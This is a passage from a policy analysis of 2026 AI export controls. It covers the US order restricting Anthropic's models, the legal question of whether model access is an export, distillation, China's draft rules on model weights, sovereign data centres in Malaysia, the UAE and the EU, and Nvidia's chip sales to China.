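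The government gained a good deal from the episode. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on releases of future models and to report malicious activity. The order succeeded as a way to gain influence over releases, but it kept this level of ability away from foreigners for only 18 days.

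### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a BIS notice to a single company. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal grounds did not fit the order well. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia. Yet he restricted everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including Canadians and Britons. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

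It is less clear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights, source code or design. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules for much the same reason. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

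The government could reply, as Rozenshtein suggests, that the models' answers might be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any kind of answer as controlled.

The other reply is that users can reconstruct some of a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

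Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while a Harvard Law Review article describes it as a strained fit. The article seems to have the better argument on chatbot access, partly because the House thought it necessary to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The government's case is stronger for the weights, which are technology under any reading. An order limited to the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

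No court has ruled on any of this. Legion, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Governments usually have the authority to control a flow before they have the means. In this case the government's authority was in doubt, but it had the means because Anthropic obeyed rather than risk criminal penalties.

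### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. IP addresses show roughly where users are, not their nationality. Blocking foreign addresses would also have shut out Americans abroad, whom the order did not cover.

Many requests also come from software rather than directly from people. Suppose a company has 200 salespeople, 30 of them foreign, who use a tool with Fable built into it. Anthropic may see only the company as its customer and would have to trust it to keep the 30 out. National Law Review (2026) advised companies to check their internal tools, automated agents and any system that automatically switches to the newest model. Legion had a similar problem because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada.

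With more time, a provider could ask for passports, as banks do. That would be expensive for a model that Anthropic described as available to hundreds of millions of people. If one user in 100 needed a manual check, a service with 200 million users would have 2 million cases to examine. Many users would presumably leave rather than wait.

The partial release of 26 June avoided this difficulty by approving organisations one at a time. A government can probably control a hosted model quite tightly if it is willing to limit access to a list of approved organisations, but it then has to decide who is on the list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

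The order was fast and powerful, but it could not be limited to its intended targets. Sceptics can point out that one letter stopped a worldwide service within hours. Hyperglobalists can answer that the government managed this only by cutting off its own citizens' access, including that of people who were using the models to defend computer systems.

### Distillation

A rule that keeps people from using a model may not keep its abilities from spreading through distillation. A developer distils a model by sending it many requests, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

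A developer that distils another model still needs a model of its own to start from and chips to train it on, so chip controls still matter. Its model will probably learn most about the kinds of task the developer asked about.

American officials say that Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about it in September 2026, and federal investigators have found developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. These findings are good evidence that some Chinese companies distill American models, but they don't show how much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models. American developers and officials have reasons to credit distillation rather than their competitors' skill.

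A rule against foreign users does little to stop people who lie about their identity. Providers can do more by limiting how much each account uses and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. But a business that answers a million customer queries a day also sends many similar requests, so strict limits would annoy some of providers' best customers. Access rules also don't cover answers that honest customers have published.

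Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation, but officials had taken no punitive action by mid-November, according to The Straits Times. Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers and suppliers, but could not remove the capabilities its model had already gained. In his Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras warns against treating all distillation as theft. He wants prosecutors to consider how a developer got access to a model and what it did with the outputs.

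A second order, given to a provider that has had months to prepare, would help show how well governments can control hosted models. If the provider could exclude most foreigners and keep serving Americans, the failure of June 2026 was mainly due to short notice. Officials could measure this by asking testers in several countries to try to open accounts. A court ruling or the passage of the Remote Access Security Act would address the legal question.

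Blocking foreign access to a hosted model is effective only until anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 open-weight models were, on average, about four months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, even a perfect ban would deny foreigners a model's abilities for only a few months. If the gap widened after providers cracked down on fraudulent accounts, that would suggest that distillation, or training on a closed model's outputs, had been helping open-weight developers catch up.

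### The American rule on closed weights

The US government tried to control exports of model weights before it tried to control access to chatbots. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. That much computing would take 10,000 H100 chips about 116 days of running continuously at full speed. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how the licence requirement would have worked.

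The rule would probably have been easy to enforce against the developers, because few companies had trained models that large and those companies already wanted to keep their weights secret. It would mainly have affected where they could put copies, for example in a partner's data centre abroad.

The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download. BIS excluded them for a legal reason and because an export licence for something already on the internet would be pointless. China has more difficulty separating public weights from restricted ones, because most of its leading developers publish their weights.

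### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The proposal would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if any of these is true, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

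- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

A separate entry covers models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", data that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked. An outright ban would apply to some AI tools for writing malicious code.

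The first threshold had no immediate effect on models already released. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. The second had an immediate effect because four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of their network for each request, so a model can have many parameters without needing a matching amount of computing in training.

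ChinaTalk considers the top-ten test the vaguest of the three. The ministries do not name a ranking, and a model could qualify on overall performance, popularity, safety or training efficiency. Rankings also differ from one another and change every few weeks. A developer could deliberately keep a model under 2 trillion parameters, but it would struggle to keep the model out of the top ten on every ranking.

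The same model can be free of controls or need a licence, depending on how it reaches a foreign user. The table is based on accounts by Akin and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
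| From the Chinese company's own data centre abroad | An export, though an automatic licence may be available |
| As weights for a foreign customer to run itself | An export that needs a licence |
| As weights the developer publishes for everyone | An automatic licence may be available; not controlled once public |

Beijing's exemption for online access would let foreigners use a restricted model without limit, so long as the technology stayed in China. In June, by contrast, Lutnick tried to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all. Beijing's approach is much easier to enforce, because nobody has to know a customer's nationality, and it protects Chinese companies' income from abroad. But it would do little to stop foreigners from distilling a Chinese model.

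Under China's draft, the ministry would have no authority over an open-weight model after publication, but publishing a restricted model would still require a licence. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the proposal in the state-run Global Times, describes automatic licensing as approval on filing. Officials would still know about each release beforehand, and they could later make approval less automatic. The licence would give Beijing a role before publication, after which a government can no longer control open weights.

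The ministries took comments on the proposed controls until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, treats the final rules as undecided. Since 16 October, however, an interim rule has required Chinese companies to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. They must also register deals already under way.

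ChinaTalk found no precedent for issuing such a requirement with a draft, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides. It also links the clause on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the sale reversed after a security review. The new list would let them require an export licence for a similar deal.

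Developers may already be responding to the October proposal. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Ding and Anderson place these decisions after the proposal but do not show that it caused them. Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for a model that it used to give away. ChinaTalk, however, expected some developers to rush out their largest models while the rules were unfinished.

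### American options against Chinese weights

The United States faces the problem as an importer. Chinese open-weight models are already popular with American developers, and in November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on the risks.

According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, the chairmen's main proposals are to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They do not propose a general ban on private use. Their seven-month investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak at the companies they examined, but it covered only three companies, and a hidden flaw might not show up in that time. None of the proposals is law.

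A federal ban of this kind would be fairly easy to enforce because the government is the customer and can refuse to pay, but it has to know what it is buying. A contractor that uses Cursor, for example, may not know that Cursor's model is based on Kimi. The chairmen therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product.

According to The Straits Times, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a milder approach, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. They hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing, though in mid-November it was unclear whether the idea would go further. Airbnb's customers might care that a Chinese model handles their complaints, but some may choose a service because it is cheap, and they could not judge its safety from the disclosure.

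Schnapper-Casteras warns that a wider ban would hurt American start-ups and thinks the law should regulate "conduct, not code". Prosecutors can already pursue fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and federal agencies can decline to buy a product without forbidding others to use it. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed a letter arguing that open models strengthen competition. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people run them on.

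Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that punishing conduct comes too late if thousands of companies have already installed a model with a hidden weakness. But this is a stronger reason to test models and keep them out of power stations than to forbid a student to run one on a laptop.

### The encryption precedent

American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s with strong encryption software, which the government classed as a munition for years. Companies could generally export only programs with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used a network of ordinary computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days.

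US export controls on encryption did little to stop it from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the matter in 1996. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recover the code. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

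US export controls on encryption did have some effect. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, sold a version with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption elsewhere, so millions of foreigners used weak encryption because it came with the browser. The controls worked better on companies with something to lose than on determined individuals, much as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted.

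Before publication, AI weights are easier for governments to control than encryption was. A competent programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program using mathematics from textbooks, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of training. Encryption also ran on any home computer, whereas a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 50 H100s just to hold it in memory. Smaller models are much more like encryption.

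Once published, AI model weights and encryption software pose nearly the same problem for governments, but one difference should worry supporters of a ban on Chinese models. The US encryption rules of the 1990s restricted what Americans sent abroad but left them free to use any encryption they liked, including foreign programs. A general ban on Chinese weights would restrict what people in the United States run on their own machines. To enforce it, American officials would need to find copies that nobody is selling, which they never had to do with encryption.

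### What would settle the matter for open weights

China's final rules will be the best test of whether a government can control models before they are published. If Chinese developers keep publishing models under 2 trillion parameters but stop publishing larger ones, the rules will probably be the reason. If they stop publishing models of all sizes, commercial motives are more likely. A single refused licence would also be informative, since the ministry has so far promised automatic approval for open releases.

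Whether a government can control a model after it is published depends on what the government wants to achieve. If American officials want banks and federal agencies to stop using Chinese models, auditors can check whether they have. Data from services such as OpenRouter would show part of the effect on developers. If officials want to keep a dangerous ability from criminals, audits and usage data won't help much, because a single criminal with a copy of the model could do the harm.

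Developers can remove dangerous abilities from a model before they publish its weights, as Tencent and Moonshot say they have tried to do. Ding and Anderson quote the founder of a Chinese AI safety company who considers this a good compromise but says no method can eliminate the risk completely. Independent testers could measure how well removal works by trying to train the abilities back in. Removal would have achieved very little if that took an afternoon and a few chips, but if it took a large cluster and scarce data, governments would have a way to limit the harm from open weights without trying to recall them.

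## How much control countries have over foreign-run data centres on their soil

Running a large model for thousands of users requires a data centre, whether or not the weights are public, and a data centre stays in one country. Many governments therefore want one at home. They call this "sovereign compute", meaning computing infrastructure they intend to keep under their own control. But nearly all of them import the chips, and many rely on a foreign company to run the site, so it is not obvious how much control they gain.

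### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to find out how often foreign companies operate sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers and national clouds. In mid-2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find articles about such projects in each of 193 countries, and checked every entry by hand. Where Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some only planned, with a recorded value of $360 billion. Where they could, they identified the operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides its cloud service.

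| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for nearly half of the investment. The average American-run project had about four times the recorded value of the average project run by anyone else.

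The main weakness of the data is that 36 per cent of the value has no known operator, so the American companies' share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. Investment is also only a rough measure of computing power, which few projects disclose, because a billion dollars buys much less AI computing if most of it goes on storage. The question the researchers asked probably favoured projects described as national, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before some of the largest AI projects. Their figure of about 53 per cent for the share of value operated by foreign companies seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without those, it is about 49 per cent.

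Adding the American share of world capacity, the researchers estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's compute. They call this a legal "hook", not control, and think Washington would probably have to negotiate with the host country. The study does not measure how often governments have made operators abroad comply, so it shows where governments could come into conflict but not which would win.

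### Why countries host American or Chinese clouds

If hosting a foreign cloud gives its home government some power, it matters why countries accept one cloud and not another. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, tested three explanations:

- **Economic forces.** Cloud companies follow customers, so a country that imports a lot from China should have more Chinese clouds.
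- **Great-power rivalry.** Washington and Beijing push their own companies' clouds and press other countries to reject the rival's.
- **The host's own choice.** Governments favour clouds from a power they trust and avoid those from a power they have quarrelled with.

Both political explanations predict that allies of the United States will host American clouds, so evidence from allies cannot show which is right. The explanations differ on adversaries. A great power might use cloud services to gain influence over a country it is also pressing militarily, whereas a host government that chose for itself would be expected to keep that power's clouds out. A possible example of the first is an Alibaba data centre in Manila, which the Chinese government sponsored while its ships clashed with Philippine ones.

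Researchers counted the "availability zones" of three American and three Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. A zone is roughly one to three large, linked data centres. Outside the United States and mainland China, they found 316 zones in 37 countries and territories, 219 of them American and 97 Chinese. They then used a statistical model to estimate the odds that a given zone was American, based on the host country's trade with the two powers, its membership of security groups such as NATO, and any militarised dispute with either power since 1990.

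Countries that imported relatively more from the United States hosted more American cloud zones, and so did US allies. Countries that had been in a dispute with either the United States or China tended to host the other's clouds. The published coefficients imply that a zone in an otherwise average country had about a 69 per cent chance of being American if the country had no dispute with either power, about 83 per cent after a dispute with China and about 50 per cent after one with the United States. Taiwan is the clearest example, since it imports much more from China than from the United States but hosts only American clouds. The study concludes that trade and host governments' choices explain the pattern better than pressure from the great powers does.

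The evidence is suggestive but not strong. A government that keeps Alibaba out affects every zone in the country, so the 316 zones do not represent 316 separate decisions. When the researchers allowed for unexplained differences between countries, the three effects kept their direction but were no longer statistically significant. They prefer the simpler model because 37 countries are too few for the more complicated one. A dispute could also reduce a country's attachment to a power without any decision by the host, since American companies may stay out of countries in dispute with the US government.

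The pattern can also change faster than the researchers expected. In their count, every large cloud company with zones in Malaysia was Chinese. By August 2026 the country hosted Amazon as well as Alibaba, according to *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026).

Still, the study adds an important point to Farrell and Newman's theory. A second hub state lets a country choose between the two, or at least threaten to, rather than join the only network or go without. Building a third option has proved difficult. France started a national cloud project in 2009 and closed it in 2020, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute the failure of such projects largely to their small scale.

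### What each government can do

A host country's main powers over a foreign-run data centre come before construction, when it can refuse the investment, the building permit or the electricity connection, or grant them on conditions. Once the centre is built, the country can demand information, inspect the site, tax it and decide which services its own agencies buy.

Seizing a data centre is the host government's most drastic power, but it yields less than seizing an oil field, because the machines lose value quickly and need foreign software and spare parts. Foreign customers would move their work elsewhere, and other cloud companies would probably not build there again. The threat of seizure may therefore be most useful for making an operator obey a smaller demand.

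The operator's home government can demand data without sending anyone to the site. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, require an American company to hand over data it controls anywhere in the world. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may also reach data held abroad, and lawyers think China's National Intelligence Law has similar effects. The Canadian government has long warned its agencies about this, according to *Sovereign 2.0* (2026). The German article *Cloud* reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that the CLOUD Act covers data in European data centres.

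The home government can also order the operator to cut off a customer, or stop new chips and software updates from reaching the site. A cut-off takes effect at once, but a ban on chips takes years to have its full effect because installed chips keep working. To illustrate what a cut-off might do, Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a brief, accidental failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia that froze banking apps, warehouses and security cameras in the eastern United States.

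### Four degrees of sovereign compute

Hawkins and colleagues classified compute by location, owner and chip supplier. A fourth layer is software, because a domestic company may run its data centre on foreign software. Each kind of national control protects against a different threat.

| Under national control | Protects against | Leaves the country exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A foreign government raiding the site or closing its own data centres to foreigners | Orders to a foreign operator to hand over data or stop the service |
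| Operator | Most of those orders | Loss of foreign software updates and new chips |
| Software | Hidden remote access and withdrawn updates | Loss of new chips |
| Chips | A foreign supplier's refusal to sell | Loss of the foreign machines and materials that make chips |

Governments have often started by controlling where data is held, perhaps because this is the easiest to arrange. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty concerned the movement of data within and between countries. But keeping data at home is not always safer. After the Russian attack of 2022, Ukraine moved its critical government records to American cloud companies, evidently because it feared the loss of its own data centres more than American warrants.

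Technology companies now sell products that offer countries partial sovereignty over AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they can increase domestic control over computing, data and models but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it.

No country fully controls all four layers. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer and finds alternative suppliers for the ones that worry it most. This seems sensible, but it works much better for cloud services, which have several suppliers, than for advanced chips.

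### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. By November 2026 it had approved 117 projects, and 55 were running.

Malaysia's government had little idea who was using the chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The investment bank MIDF noted in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* that the rule does not cover chips used inside Malaysia. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Johor without the trade ministry knowing.

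On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wanted to know who operates each site and where it is. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an objection from the technology website Tom's Hardware that electricity use alone is a poor guide to the number of chips. 10,000 chips working constantly could use as much electricity as a larger number that are often idle. The minister had not said whether operators would have to provide serial numbers or admit inspectors.

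The ministry is also gathering information about customers, but later in November it told a newspaper that it did not yet have details of those in China. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* quotes an analyst who finds this understandable, because most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Some only rent out space and power, and may not know who is using the machines. The digital ministry expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

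Malaysia's proposed disclosure rules would cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. A data centre full of Chinese chips would not have to declare them, although it would use as much land and electricity. The plan therefore looks designed mainly to reassure Washington, but it would also give Malaysian officials information they have never had, which they could later use for their own purposes.

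The case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, shows how limited Malaysia's independence was. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips made by the American company Nvidia for China's Alibaba, in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called reports that its sites had helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity.

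On 12 November Johari said that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A day later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any. Less than two weeks after Johari's statement, Malaysia's investment agency was preparing to advise every data centre in the country not to serve Megaspeed and six related or allegedly related companies. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that the agency did so because the United States had put the companies on its Entity List.

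Huynh argues that Malaysia's policy of hosting both American and Chinese clouds strengthens its interdependence sovereignty, because it can turn to one power if the other threatens it. He thinks the drawback is that the policy exposes data to both countries' laws. The argument is reasonable for ordinary cloud services, but the events of November suggest it is weaker for AI. If a Chinese cloud company in Johor depends on Nvidia chips, Malaysia still depends on American goodwill when it uses that company. The November 2026 BIS rule also exempts American-owned companies from the licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, and analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect demand to move towards American customers and operators without Chinese links.

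Malaysia still has something to offer, because Washington needs its officials to inspect the data centres. It could ask for easier licences in return.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has tied itself to one power more openly. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to Shanaka Anslem Perera's *The Sovereign AI Stack*, OpenAI is developing it with the Emirati company G42, the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. That would power around 140,000 H100 chips, assuming the common rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling.

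In Malaysia the state is mostly a landlord and regulator, whereas in the UAE a national company, G42, is one of the developers. Its involvement could bring the country a share of the income, trained engineers and some influence over who gets the capacity. That influence depends on details such as who holds the administrators' passwords and which country's courts would hear a dispute. The chips are American, and the US government can withdraw the presumption of approval that BIS now applies to shipments to the UAE.

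This arrangement gives the UAE far more computing power than a national project could have. The UAE gives up the option of playing the United States against China, at least for its largest cluster, in return for a better position with the United States. That may be a good trade-off for a small country with money and energy but no chip industry. The arrangement protects the UAE well against a shortage of computing power, but it would do little to protect the country in a serious quarrel with Washington.

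### The European Union

The EU is trying to use its power as a customer. Three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law published on 3 June. European companies' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Nine days after the Commission published the draft, Anthropic switched off its newest models. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, this did more for the EU's case than any policy paper could have.

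The draft would require public bodies to assess the risks of each use of the cloud and buy a service at one of four levels of assurance. The table gives the main conditions and the share of government data the Commission expects at each level.

| Level | Main conditions | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU; foreign owners allowed | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU; a foreign owner must be unable to read data, interrupt the service or impose its own country's sanctions | 20% |
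| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens; no foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

Level 1 mostly concerns location, so American companies can meet it from the data centres they already have in Europe. Level 2 is harder to judge. Suppose an American company sets up a German subsidiary whose staff alone hold the passwords and encryption keys. If Washington ordered the parent company to cut off a German ministry, the parent would lack the technical means, but it would still own the subsidiary and could try to replace its managers. Auditors would have to decide whether the legal and technical barriers were good enough. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying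 that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

Two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft response to the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on 11 November. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they fear "sovereignty washing", in which companies get the label without providing the independence. They want common standards and accredited auditors, so that companies cannot seek out the most lenient country. Parliament has not yet taken a final position, and the law could still change a great deal, especially the exception that lets the Commission approve foreign countries at level 3. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027.

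The draft would also simplify permits for new data centres, as part of a plan to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* puts the cost at about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The plan does not limit who may build, and the European Pirate Party has warned that it could strengthen large American companies. Compared with that €200 billion, the Commission's contract for sovereign cloud services, awarded in April to four mainly European groups, was worth €180 million. The EU may therefore end up with much more computing on its territory and foreign operators running a larger share of it, while its most sensitive public services move to European operators.

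Huynh expects the draft to make sensitive data harder for foreign authorities to reach, but also to raise costs and make services less capable for a while. He thinks it will do little for the EU's interdependence sovereignty, because most users will stay with the same foreign companies. The criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) also cover software but expressly leave out hardware. A ministry could therefore buy a service that meets the strictest level, with a European provider, European staff and audited software, even if all the AI chips it runs on come from Nvidia.

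## Why governments relax controls, and whether controls wear out

A European ministry that runs its AI on Nvidia chips depends on export rules that the US government can change at short notice. American officials have changed the rules for China several times since early 2025, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. Hyperglobalists and sceptics disagree most sharply about such reversals. When restricted goods get past a control or officials drop it, hyperglobalists conclude that the government was unable to maintain the control, while sceptics conclude that it chose not to maintain it.

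In principle, the answer depends on whether stricter enforcement would have reduced the flow. Strange would probably have found this too simple. Officials can be able to enforce a rule but not dare to, because companies and markets could do too much harm in response.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the American limits. Its TPP is only about 15 per cent of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. The Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025 without a grace period, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025), and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory because the chip had no other buyers.

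A month later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* reports that he said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent without stopping China from developing competing technology. The figures were Huang's own, and Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.

In July 2025 the administration promised licences for the H20 after all. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Chinese officials then questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. By October, Huang was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

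In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- Sales must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
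- Chinese buyers have to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.
- The chips pay a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country for that test.

The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its money on the way in.

Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that Beijing was limiting sales that Washington had licensed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. If all of them were H200s at roughly $30,000 each, the total would be 80,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 works out at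 about 120,000 H100e a quarter, so legal sales may have delivered less than smuggling.

Reuters reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia itself stopped the shipments, without giving a reason. This may have made little difference. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused to accept the chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

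The episode does not support the claim that Washington could not maintain the control. The H20 restriction was still stopping legal sales when officials relaxed it, as Nvidia's unsold stock shows. Smuggling continued, but officials did not cite it as their reason for the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang had been making a similar argument to the administration for months.

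Beijing's role in the H200 trade also counts against the hyperglobalist view. Nvidia, the US government and several of China's largest companies all wanted the trade, yet Chinese officials held up most of it at the border. Their task was easier than the Americans', though, because they were restraining a few well-known companies at home.

### Megaspeed

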